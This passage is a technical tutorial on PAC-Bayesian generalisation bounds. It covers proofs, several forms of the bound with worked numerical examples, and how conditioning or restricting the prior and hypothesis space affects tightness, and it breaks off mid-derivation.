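# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds, and when constraining the hypothesis space tightens them

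## What does a generalisation bound promise, and why would fewer hypotheses help?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how badly a machine-learning model can do on new data, given how well it did on its training data. PAC-Bayesian bounds, which date from the late 1990s, are a family of such theorems that apply to probability distributions over models as well as to single models. Researchers use them to certify trained classifiers without setting aside a test set, and to explain why very large neural networks predict well on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj, 2019) traces to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984.

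People often claim that these bounds tighten when the learner considers only models that satisfy some constraint, such as a symmetry or a limit on size. The intuition comes from an older, simpler theorem about finite sets of models.

### The setting

A *hypothesis* h is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, such as labelling an e-mail "spam" or "not spam". The *hypothesis space* H is the set of rules the learner could output. For a neural network of fixed design, every setting of the weights gives one hypothesis. A *loss* scores each prediction from 0 to 1. In classification, it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

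The *risk* R(h) is the average loss of h on new examples, which for classification is its error rate. The learner can't compute the risk because the distribution of the examples is unknown, but it can compute the *empirical risk* R̂(h), the average loss on the n training examples. A generalisation bound is an inequality with R(h) on the left and computable quantities on the right.

The theorems below assume that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one distribution. People call them distribution-free because they assume nothing about what that distribution looks like. If spammers change their methods after training, the new e-mails come from a different distribution and the guarantee no longer applies.

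A training sample may also, by chance, contain only easy cases, and then even a correct calculation will underestimate the risk. Each bound therefore holds "with probability at least 1−δ", where the user picks a small failure probability δ in advance. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis* (Shawe-Taylor, 2021) describes δ as the probability of being misled by the training set. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each drew their own sample and applied the same theorem, the inequality would fail for at most about one team in twenty. As with a confidence interval, the probability is over the draw of the sample, and the risk of any given hypothesis is a fixed number.

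The right-hand side is an upper limit on the true risk, which may be far lower. When this limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, the bound is *vacuous* because every hypothesis satisfies it.

### From one hypothesis to many

Take first a single hypothesis that someone chose before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the sample flatters it by more than ε:

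Pr[ R(h) − R̂(h) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most √(log(1/δ) / (2n)), with natural logarithms here and throughout. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.039. This bound applies when a hypothesis is evaluated on a held-out test set. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) note in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* that examples used for evaluation cannot also be used for learning, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

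Hoeffding's inequality alone does not let the learner reuse the training sample to bound the risk, because the learner picked its hypothesis for doing well on that sample. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every rule has a risk of one half, and suppose H contains 2^20 rules (about a million) that guess at random. On a sample of 20 examples, each rule has one chance in 2^20 of matching every label, so on average one rule gets all 20 right. A learner that searches for the lowest training error will often find a rule with a perfect score, even though that rule's risk is still one half.

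The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every hypothesis at once. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, sets out the proof. For each h there is a bad event, that the sample flatters h by more than ε, with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities; this is the *union bound*. So the chance that the sample flatters any hypothesis in H by more than ε is at most |H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to δ and solving again gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for all h in H,

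R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Since the inequality covers all of H simultaneously, the learner may search H by any method and keep whatever it finds.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term falls from 0.092 for 2^20 hypotheses to 0.070 for 2^10, which is the source of the intuition that restriction tightens a bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats log|H| both as a penalty for searching the class and as the description length of the selected hypothesis. Identifying one hypothesis takes 20 bits in the larger class and 10 in the smaller.

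Cutting the set from 2^20 hypotheses to 2^10 removes 99.9 per cent of them but lowers the bound on true error by only about two percentage points, because the number of hypotheses enters the bound through a logarithm inside a square root. The removed hypotheses may also include the ones that fitted the training data best. If the lowest training error among the remaining hypotheses is more than 0.021 above the lowest in the full set, the restriction makes the bound worse.

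The square root in the bound disappears when the chosen hypothesis makes no training mistakes. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−nε). The same union bound then limits the risk to (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n. In the running example, the smaller hypothesis class lowers this limit from 0.017 to 0.010, a reduction of about two-fifths, compared with less than a quarter for the general bound.

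### Unequal weights

The proof above shared out the failure probability equally, δ/|H| to each hypothesis. Nothing requires that. Choose any weights P(h) that sum to one, fix them before looking at the data, and allot δ·P(h) to hypothesis h. The same argument gives, for all h at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, interprets log(1/P(h)) as the description length of h, so a hypothesis with a large weight has a short description and a small penalty. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the finite-class bound. The bound holds whether or not the weights are accurate, but it is looser if they favour hypotheses that turn out to fit badly.

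Giving hypotheses unequal weights lets the bound cover infinite classes. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) apply it to decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to label them. Suppose the questions come in a fixed order and each depth d gets a total weight of 1/(d(d+1)), divided equally among its labellings. These totals sum to one over all depths. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is then 0.074 for a tree of depth 3, 0.16 at depth 6 and 0.60 at depth 10. A learner that ends up with a shallow tree therefore gets a useful guarantee, even though tree depth is unlimited and |H| is infinite.

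The same device weakens the case for discarding any hypotheses. Suppose a designer suspects that a good hypothesis lies among a particular 2^10 of the earlier 2^20. The designer can give half the total weight to this group and half to the others, instead of deleting the others. The penalty for a favoured hypothesis is then 0.073, compared with 0.070 after deletion. For the others, it rises only from 0.092 to 0.094. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) observes, a prior concentrated on part of the class gives nearly the same bound as a reduced class.

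### Distributions over hypotheses

The Occam bound is vacuous for models with real-valued parameters when P is a continuous distribution, because every individual setting of a network's weights then has probability zero and log(1/P(h)) is infinite. The bound is also looser than necessary, since its penalty depends on the probability of one exact hypothesis even when thousands of neighbouring hypotheses fit the data equally well. PAC-Bayesian theory addresses both problems by letting the learner output a distribution over hypotheses.

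A PAC-Bayesian bound uses two distributions over the hypothesis space H. The *prior* P is fixed without looking at the data used in the bound. The learner chooses the *posterior* Q after seeing that data. Both names come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and a model of the data. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the learner may choose any Q, and P need not express anyone's beliefs.

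The *randomised predictor* makes each prediction using a hypothesis freshly drawn from Q. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over draws of h from Q, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is the corresponding average of R̂(h).

The penalty depends on how far Q has moved from P. The theory measures this by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is the average under Q of the log-ratio of the two distributions. For a finite or countable H,

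KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) · log( Q(h) / P(h) )

Suppose H has just two hypotheses, the prior gives each a weight of one half, and after seeing the data the learner settles on weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The unit is the *nat*, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Other choices give quite different values:

| Prior P | Posterior Q | KL(Q‖P), in nats |
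|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.758 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | infinite |

The divergence is zero only when Q equals the prior P. It grows as Q puts more weight on hypotheses to which P gave little, and it is infinite if Q gives any weight to a hypothesis that P excluded. In the third row, the learner commits to a single hypothesis h, so the divergence is log(1/P(h)) = log 2, as in the Occam bound.

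One common form of the PAC-Bayesian bound, whose proof and variants belong to the next section, states that with probability at least 1−δ, for every posterior Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Apart from the extra log(2√n), this is the Occam bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of log(1/P(h)). The gain comes from spreading Q over several hypotheses. If 2^20 hypotheses have equal prior weights and 2^10 of them fit the training data equally well, a learner that picks one of those 2^10 has a divergence of 20·log 2, or 13.9 nats. A learner that spreads Q evenly over all 2^10 has a divergence of 10·log 2, or 6.9 nats. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the penalty from 0.102 to 0.084, although H and the training error are the same in both cases.

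### Where the bound came from

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson took the first step in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). According to Shawe-Taylor's later slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2010), they bounded the error in terms of the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the region of hypotheses consistent with the training data. A larger sphere, which means more room around a good hypothesis, gives a tighter bound.

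*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) gave the Occam bound for countable classes and a theorem about learners that draw a hypothesis at random from a chosen set U, according to the prior restricted to U and rescaled. The KL divergence of such a posterior from the prior is log(1/P(U)), so a set of good hypotheses adds less to the bound when it has more prior probability. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the result to arbitrary posteriors, and the 2003 article gave a more direct proof, suggested by Robert Schapire. McAllester aimed to let designers build knowledge of the problem into a prior, as Bayesians do, while keeping a guarantee that holds even if that knowledge is wrong.

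The resulting inequality depends on n, δ, the training error and KL(Q‖P), but not on |H|. Guedj writes that the KL term "captures the complexity of the set of predictors". That is a fair description when the prior is uniform over a finite set and the posterior puts all its weight on one member, because the term then equals log|H|. In general it is imprecise, since two learners with the same H can have very different divergences. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) instead emphasises that these bounds depend on which hypotheses are likely, and that a space of any size can have a small penalty. Adding a billion hypotheses to H would not change the bound if both P and Q gave them zero weight.

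## How is the PAC-Bayesian bound proved, and how do its versions differ?

The PAC-Bayesian bound does not depend on the number of hypotheses because its proof averages over the prior, which leaves a single random quantity to control. The proof then converts the result from the prior to whatever posterior the learner chose. The Occam bound, by contrast, is proved by adding up a separate failure probability for each hypothesis. The simplest version of the PAC-Bayesian bound goes back to a 2003 preprint by Olivier Catoni, and Alquier builds his tutorial around it.

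### The proof

Fix a prior P and a number λ > 0 before seeing the data, and start with one hypothesis h. Hoeffding's lemma, from which the inequality of the same name follows, limits an exponential average of the gap between risk and training error:

E_S[ exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) )

Here E_S is the average over all samples S of n examples. The exponential weights large gaps very heavily, so this average stays small only if few samples give h an error far below its true error.

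Next, divide by the right-hand side and average over hypotheses drawn from the prior:

M(S) = E_P[ exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n) ) ]

M(S) is an average over h, and the averages over h and over samples can be taken in either order. Averaging over samples first gives at most 1 for each h, so the mean of M(S) over samples is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, log M(S) ≤ log(1/δ).

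It remains to get from P to Q. The *change-of-measure inequality* does this. For any function g on H and any distribution Q,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(g)]

*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a short proof for finite H that E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(g)]. The average under Q of log( P(h)·exp(g(h)) / Q(h) ) equals E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P). By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average under Q of P(h)·exp(g(h))/Q(h). That average is at most E_P[exp(g)], since the Q(h) cancels. In the earlier example, the two hypotheses have prior weights of one half each and posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If g is 2 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 0.368 + 1.434 = 1.802. The general case is named after Donsker and Varadhan, who proved it in the 1970s, but according to Alquier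 the finite case was already an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback.

Now put g(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n). The last term on the right becomes log M(S), which is at most log(1/δ) on all but a fraction δ of samples. Dividing by λ gives, for every Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ) / λ

This is the *linear form* of the bound. A larger λ shrinks the KL term but increases λ/(8n).

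### Why any posterior is allowed, but not any prior

The only probabilistic step in the proof bounds M(S), which depends on P but not on Q. The change-of-measure inequality holds for every sample and every Q. So whenever the bound on M(S) holds, the PAC-Bayesian bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including one the learner found by minimising the bound itself. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains, the change-of-measure inequality replaces the union bound, and it still works when H is uncountable.

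The proof needs the prior to be independent of the sample at one step, where it swaps the two averages. If P changes with S, they can't be swapped, because the weights on the hypotheses differ from sample to sample. In the earlier case of 2^20 rules that guess at random on 20 examples, some rule gets every label right in about 63 per cent of samples. If someone puts the whole prior on that rule after seeing the sample and sets Q = P, then KL(Q‖P) = 0. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 22, the formula then gives a limit of 0.27, although the true risk is 0.5. M(S) is about 2,900 on each such sample, so its average over all samples is far above 1.

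The proof requires only that the prior P be independent of the sample. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, point out that P may therefore depend on the unknown distribution behind the data. Data-dependent priors are attempts to exploit this freedom.

### Three forms with their constants

The linear form measures the gap between risk and training error as their difference. The proofs of other versions follow the same steps with a different measure of the gap. In 2009 Germain and colleagues proved a generic theorem that covers any convex function of risk and training error. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) uses this theorem to derive all the forms below.

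The most important alternative is the *binary kl*, the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log( (1−q)/(1−p) )

It leads to the Langford–Seeger–Maurer bound, which holds with probability at least 1−δ for all Q:

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n

The 2√n comes from the exponential moment. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013, first circulated in 2004), Maurer shows that the average over samples of exp( n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ) is at most 2√n. By convexity, he can replace losses between 0 and 1 with losses of exactly 0 or 1 that have the same mean. The unknown risk R(h) then cancels out, leaving a sum that depends only on n, which he estimates with Stirling's formula. For 0–1 losses, the average is also at least √n unless the risk is exactly 0 or 1. The previous version of the theorem had log(2n)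 and a divisor of n−1. Maurer calls his improvement "not spectacular", but at n = 10,000 it reduces a bound's failure probability from 1/100 to below 1/10,000. He identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the argument.

The resulting upper bound on the risk is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side. This p has no closed form, but bisection finds it quickly because the divergence increases with p above R̂(Q).

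Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q−p)², turns the binary-kl bound into the one quoted earlier, McAllester's *square-root form*:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

McAllester's 1999 version had slightly worse constants, with log(1/δ) + (5/2)·log n + 8 in place of log(2√n/δ), and it divided by 2n−1.

The third form is Catoni's. His name attaches both to the linear form above and to a sharper bound from his 2007 monograph, again for a λ fixed in advance:

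R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −λR̂(Q)/n − (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n ) ] / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) )

Neither bound has the √n inside the logarithm. Applying 1 − exp(−x) ≤ x to the sharper bound gives a looser one whose numerator is linear in R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), so the same posterior minimises both.

### The forms on one example

Suppose a randomised classifier makes 2 per cent errors on n = 10,000 training examples, with KL(Q‖P) = 500 nats and δ = 0.05. Then log(2√n/δ) = 8.3, and the square-root form adds √(508.3/20,000) = 0.159 to the training error, for a bound of 0.179. With the same data, prior and posterior, inverting the binary kl at 508.3/10,000 = 0.0508 gives a bound of 0.0995.

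The difference comes from the variance of the loss. A classifier with error rate R has a 0–1 loss with variance R(1−R), which is 0.25 at R = 0.5 and about 0.02 at R = 0.02, so low error rates are easier to estimate. Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality both use the maximum variance, 0.25, while the binary kl accounts for how the variance changes with the error rate. At zero training error, the kl bound on the true error is at most (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/n, with no square root, as in the simpler bound for a hypothesis that makes no training mistakes.

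The table repeats the calculation for three training errors, with n, δ and the KL divergence unchanged.

| Form | R̂ = 0 | R̂ = 0.02 | R̂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.559 |
| Binary kl, inverted | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.559 |
| Linear, λ = 6,300 | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.559 |
| Catoni 2007, λ = 16,800 | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.632 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.102 | 0.139 | 0.659 |

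The last row is a 2017 bound that Alquier includes in his survey. In the notation used here it states that, for all λ between 0 and 2n at once,

R(Q) ≤ [ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/λ ] / ( 1 − λ/(2n) )

The PAC-Bayes-λ bound comes from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (q−p)²/(2p), valid for q < p, which is much tighter than Pinsker's when p is small and looser when p is large. The bound is computationally convenient because a learner can minimise it by alternating between λ and Q.

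The inverted binary kl bound is never looser than the square-root form, so there is no reason to report the square-root form as a certificate. Near an error rate of one half, the two agree to three decimal places. People still use the simpler forms because they are easy to read and optimise. If a paper compares an unconstrained model under the square-root form with a constrained model under the binary kl, most of the improvement may come from the change of inequality.

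### What a free choice of λ costs

The best λ depends on R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which are unknown before training, and a bad guess can make the bound much looser. In the running example, the linear form gives 0.179 at λ = 6,300 and 0.54 at λ = 1,000. Computing the bound for many values of λ and reporting the smallest is invalid, because each λ has its own set of unlucky samples. This is the same mistake as testing many hypotheses and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best one. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) reports this error in two published extensions of McAllester's bound, by Guedj and Pujol and by Hellström and Durisi, and cites a 2021 paper by Banerjee and Montúfar for it. Hellström and Durisi corrected theirs the same year.

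One valid approach is to list the candidate values in advance and apply a union bound over the list, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(m/δ) for m candidates. With the list 1, 2, …, 10,000, this adds 9.2 nats, and the linear bound in the example becomes 0.180. Alquier recommends a geometric list (1, e, e², …), for which the added term grows only like log log n. Here that list has ten members and adds 2.3 nats, but its closest value to the optimum is 8,103, and the bound is 0.184. This bound is looser because, with a KL divergence of 500 nats, the spacing of the list matters more than its length.

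For Catoni's sharper bound, it is known quite precisely how much choosing λ after seeing the data loosens the bound. Foong and colleagues, using Germain's result, note that minimising the bound over λ after seeing the data would yield exactly the inverted binary kl with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ). In the example, that is 0.0989 against 0.0995. Conversely, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that Catoni's bound holds for all λ simultaneously if one adds at most log(2 + √(2n)) to the KL term, about 5 nats here. Anyone who inverts the binary kl is therefore already using the best λ, and the log(2√n/δ) term already includes the penalty for choosing it. For unbounded losses, where the binary kl is not available, Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024) optimise exactly over λ with a penalty of order log n in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*.

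Five nats are negligible beside 500, but they matter in small problems. In one setting that Foong and colleagues study, with n = 30, a training error of 0.02, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, the binary kl gives a bound of 0.232, while Catoni's bound with λ = 67 gives 0.161. They also prove that no convex function in the generic theorem can give a smaller value than the binary kl bound with its log(2√n) term removed. They left open whether that expression is a valid bound, a question that dates from Langford's 2002 thesis.

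The same group then measured how tight the bounds can get. They trained learners on 80,000 synthetic one-dimensional classification tasks, tuning the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound to minimise the average certificate. With 30 examples per task, the binary kl was the loosest of the PAC-Bayesian forms, and a Catoni bound with a tuned λ came very close to the theoretical limit. The lowest certificate came from a held-out test set and an exact binomial calculation, but its classifier had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian ones because it learned from only 12 of the 30 examples.

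### The best posterior for the linear form

For a fixed λ, the linear form is easy to minimise over Q, since only R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ depends on it. Define the *Gibbs posterior* Q_λ by reweighting the prior:

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·exp(−λR̂(h)) / E_P[exp(−λR̂)]

Writing out KL(Q‖Q_λ) from its definition and rearranging gives an exact identity for every Q:

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = −(1/λ)·log E_P[exp(−λR̂)] + KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ

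The first term on the right does not involve Q. The second is zero when Q = Q_λ and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser, and the smallest value that the linear bound can take is

−(1/λ)·log E_P[exp(−λR̂)] + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ

The first term of this minimum behaves like a softened minimum of the training error, and it is never below the lowest R̂(h) in H. If hypotheses with training error at most r have total prior weight p, the average E_P[exp(−λR̂)] is at least p·exp(−λr), so the term is at most r + log(1/p)/λ. A good guarantee therefore requires hypotheses with a reasonable share of the prior weight to have low training error. A group of hypotheses with fairly low training error and a large total prior weight may lower the bound more than a single hypothesis with very low training error and a tiny prior weight.

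Suppose there are 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses and n = 1,000, and that 2^10 of the hypotheses have a training error of 0.02 while the rest have 0.5. With λ = 280 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs posterior is almost uniform over the good group. The softened minimum is 0.045, and the whole bound is 0.090. Putting all the posterior weight on a single good hypothesis gives 0.115 from the same formula. P enters the minimum only through E_P[exp(−λR̂)], so excluding hypotheses can change the best linear bound only by changing this average.

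The parameter λ affects the predictor as well as the bound. At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error. Alquier warns that a poor λ therefore has worse consequences for the Gibbs posterior than for an ordinary training-error minimiser, where it worsens the bound but doesn't change the predictor.

For a neural network the Gibbs posterior is usually too complicated to sample from exactly. A common substitute is to minimise the bound over Gaussian distributions only. If P has mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and Q has mean m and standard deviation s, then

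KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1 )

The second term grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. With d = 1,000, it is 318 nats when s = σ/2 and 1,808 nats when s = σ/10. A network that still classifies well after large random changes to its weights allows a wider posterior, which is why "flat" minima of the training loss give tighter PAC-Bayesian bounds.

### From a random predictor to a single model

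All these bounds apply to a predictor that draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for each prediction. Most people want to deploy one fixed model, and several methods can give a guarantee for it.

The simplest choice of Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, which gives the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithm. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows this for the square-root form. This choice suits models stored in a limited number of bits, but not continuous priors.

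A *single-draw bound* works with continuous priors. Alquier shows that, for any fixed rule that turns a sample into a posterior Q, with probability at least 1−δ over both the sample and one draw of h from Q,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ/(8n) + ( log( Q(h)/P(h) ) + log(1/δ) ) / λ

where Q(h)/P(h) is a ratio of densities if the distributions are continuous. The KL divergence is the average of that log-ratio, so a typical draw pays about the same as before. What weakens is the quantifier. The bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once, and a user who draws ten models and keeps the one with the best certificate must divide δ by ten. Clerico and colleagues used a bound of this kind for gradient descent from a random starting point. They took the distribution of the starting weights as P and that of the final weights as Q, so the guarantee applies to the trained network itself and no extra noise is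 needed.

Convexity sometimes lets users keep the centre of the posterior. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, the averaged prediction does at least as well as the randomised predictor does on average, so the same bound applies. In classification, a weighted majority vote errs only when hypotheses with at least half of Q's weight err, so its risk is at most 2R(Q). In the running example, this would turn 0.10 into 0.20. Later bounds reduce this factor of 2 by accounting for how often different hypotheses err on the same examples.

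Averaging the weights of a neural network is harder, because the loss is not convex in the weights. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an exact decomposition. Let w̄ be the mean of Q. The bound for the model at w̄ has R̂(w̄) in place of R̂(Q), the usual complexity term, and one extra penalty:

( R(w̄) − R(Q) ) − ( R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q) )

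The first bracket compares the central model with the random one on new data, and the second compares them on the training sample. For smooth losses and smooth networks, this penalty is at most a quantity that shrinks like 1/√n and depends on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The penalty also shrinks as Q narrows, but a narrow Gaussian has a large KL divergence, so the width of Q has to balance the two.

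Older results for deterministic networks use *margins*. An example's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. As Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe it, the approach of Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) keeps only the random weights whose outputs stay within γ/4 of the central model's outputs, for some margin γ. The central model's error on new data is then at most the random model's error at margin γ/2, and the training error in the final bound counts every example whose margin is γ or less. This works for classification, but gradient methods cannot optimise a margin count directly, so the loss in the bound differs from the loss used in training.

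### Divergences other than KL

The KL divergence enters only through the change-of-measure step, so using a different inequality there changes the penalty. One reason to do so is that KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q gives weight to anything that P excludes. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) replaces KL with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set, or with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Both stay finite when Q gives weight outside the support of P, and both allow the prior and posterior to be point masses. However, the total variation version requires a classical bound that holds uniformly over H, so the result again depends on the size of H, and the Wasserstein version requires the generalisation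 gap to vary smoothly across hypotheses. Bounds with the χ² divergence exist for heavy-tailed losses, but an early one grows with 1/δ, whereas the KL bounds grow with log(1/δ).

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace √KL with √(KL·TV), up to logarithmic factors, where TV is the total variation distance between Q and P. The dependence on δ remains logarithmic. Because TV is at most 1, the new penalty is never larger in order of magnitude. It helps most when Q agrees with P almost everywhere. For example, if Q mixes 99 per cent of P with 1 per cent of a single hypothesis of prior weight exp(−1000), then KL is about 9.9 and TV about 0.01, so the main term falls by a factor of ten. Learned posteriors are seldom this close to the prior. When Q is the prior restricted to a set of prior weight p, KL is log(1/p) and TV is 1−p, so for p = 2^(−10) TV is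 0.999 and the improvement is negligible.

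## What happens to the bound when hypotheses are excluded?

Excluding hypotheses tightens the best linear bound if it raises the average E_P[exp(−λR̂)] under the prior P, and loosens the bound if it lowers that average. We can exclude hypotheses by deleting them from the space H, preventing the posterior Q from giving them weight, or removing their prior weight. People call all three "restricting the hypothesis space", but only removing prior weight can lower the bound.

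### Deletion, confinement and conditioning

Let A be the constraint set, meaning the hypotheses that satisfy some restriction, and suppose that its prior weight P(A) is greater than zero.

*Deletion* removes every hypothesis outside A from H and leaves P and Q unchanged, which makes sense only if Q had no weight outside A. The bound then stays the same. R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) are averages under Q, so they involve only hypotheses in A, whose losses and prior weights have not changed. The remaining prior weights sum to P(A) instead of one, but the bound still holds because dropping terms from the prior average in the proof, M(S), cannot increase M(S).

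*Confinement* forces Q to put all its weight on A while P stays the same. The learner then minimises the same expression over fewer distributions, so the minimum can't go down. Confinement also has a fixed cost. Let P_A be the *conditioned prior*, which is P restricted to A and rescaled to total weight one, so that P(h) = P(A)·P_A(h) for every h in A. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every Q confined to A,

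KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_A) + log(1/P(A))

A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(Q‖P) is at least log(1/P(A)). If A holds a thousandth of the prior weight, every posterior confined to A has a divergence from the prior of at least 6.9 nats.

*Conditioning* replaces P with P_A. By the same identity, this lowers the KL divergence of every Q inside A by exactly log(1/P(A)), and R̂(Q) doesn't change. Any Q with weight outside A now has infinite divergence. Alquier explains that, for finite sets, prior weights must sum to one, so a larger set spreads them more thinly. Conditioning concentrates the weight on A. Since P_A is a prior, the designer has to choose A without looking at the data.

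Excluding half the prior weight reduces the divergence by only 0.69 nats, because the reduction is logarithmic in the weight that remains. The earlier classifier had 2 per cent training error on 10,000 examples and a divergence of 500 nats. If its posterior lies entirely within a region holding a thousandth of the prior weight, conditioning the prior on that region lowers the binary-kl bound from 0.0995 to 0.0987.

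Constraining the training procedure does not produce this reduction unless the prior is restricted too. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use. If an algorithm only outputs models in A, restricting the prior to A tightens its bound without any change to the algorithm. *Introduction to Machine Learning* covers the simplest case, in which the prior is restricted to a subset of the hypotheses and the learner picks one member of it. If the subset is finite and the prior weights its members equally, the divergence is the logarithm of the subset's size, however large the surrounding space is.

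The identity requires P(A) > 0, which many natural constraints don't satisfy. For example, a Gaussian prior over a network's weights gives probability zero to the set of networks in which two particular weights are exactly equal. A posterior confined to such a set has infinite divergence from the prior, and P_A can't be found by dividing by P(A). The designer has to define a new prior on A, for example by projecting every hypothesis to a constrained version of itself, and then compare the two bounds directly.

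### McAllester's theorem on subsets

McAllester's 1998 theorem about a learner that draws its hypothesis from a chosen set U is a case of confinement, with the conditioned prior P_U as the posterior. With the constants of the modern square-root form, it states that with probability at least 1−δ, for every U of positive prior weight at once,

R(P_U) ≤ R̂(P_U) + √( (log(1/P(U)) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

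*PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification* (Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor, 2005) describes PAC-Bayesian bounds as holding uniformly over all subsets of the hypothesis space H, whereas classical bounds hold uniformly over all hypotheses.

When the learner chooses U after seeing the data, the divergence of the posterior P_U from the prior P is log(1/P(U)). If the designer had instead fixed the same set beforehand and used P_U as both prior and posterior, the divergence would be zero, a reduction of log(1/P(U)).

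McAllester's 2003 article shows that confined posteriors are nearly as good as any others. It assumes a continuous prior density over a parameter vector and a loss that varies continuously with the parameters. Let p(r) be the density of the training error under the prior, so that p(r) is large if many hypotheses, by prior weight, have training error close to r. The article picks the error level r that minimises

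r + √( (log(1/p(r)) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n−1) )

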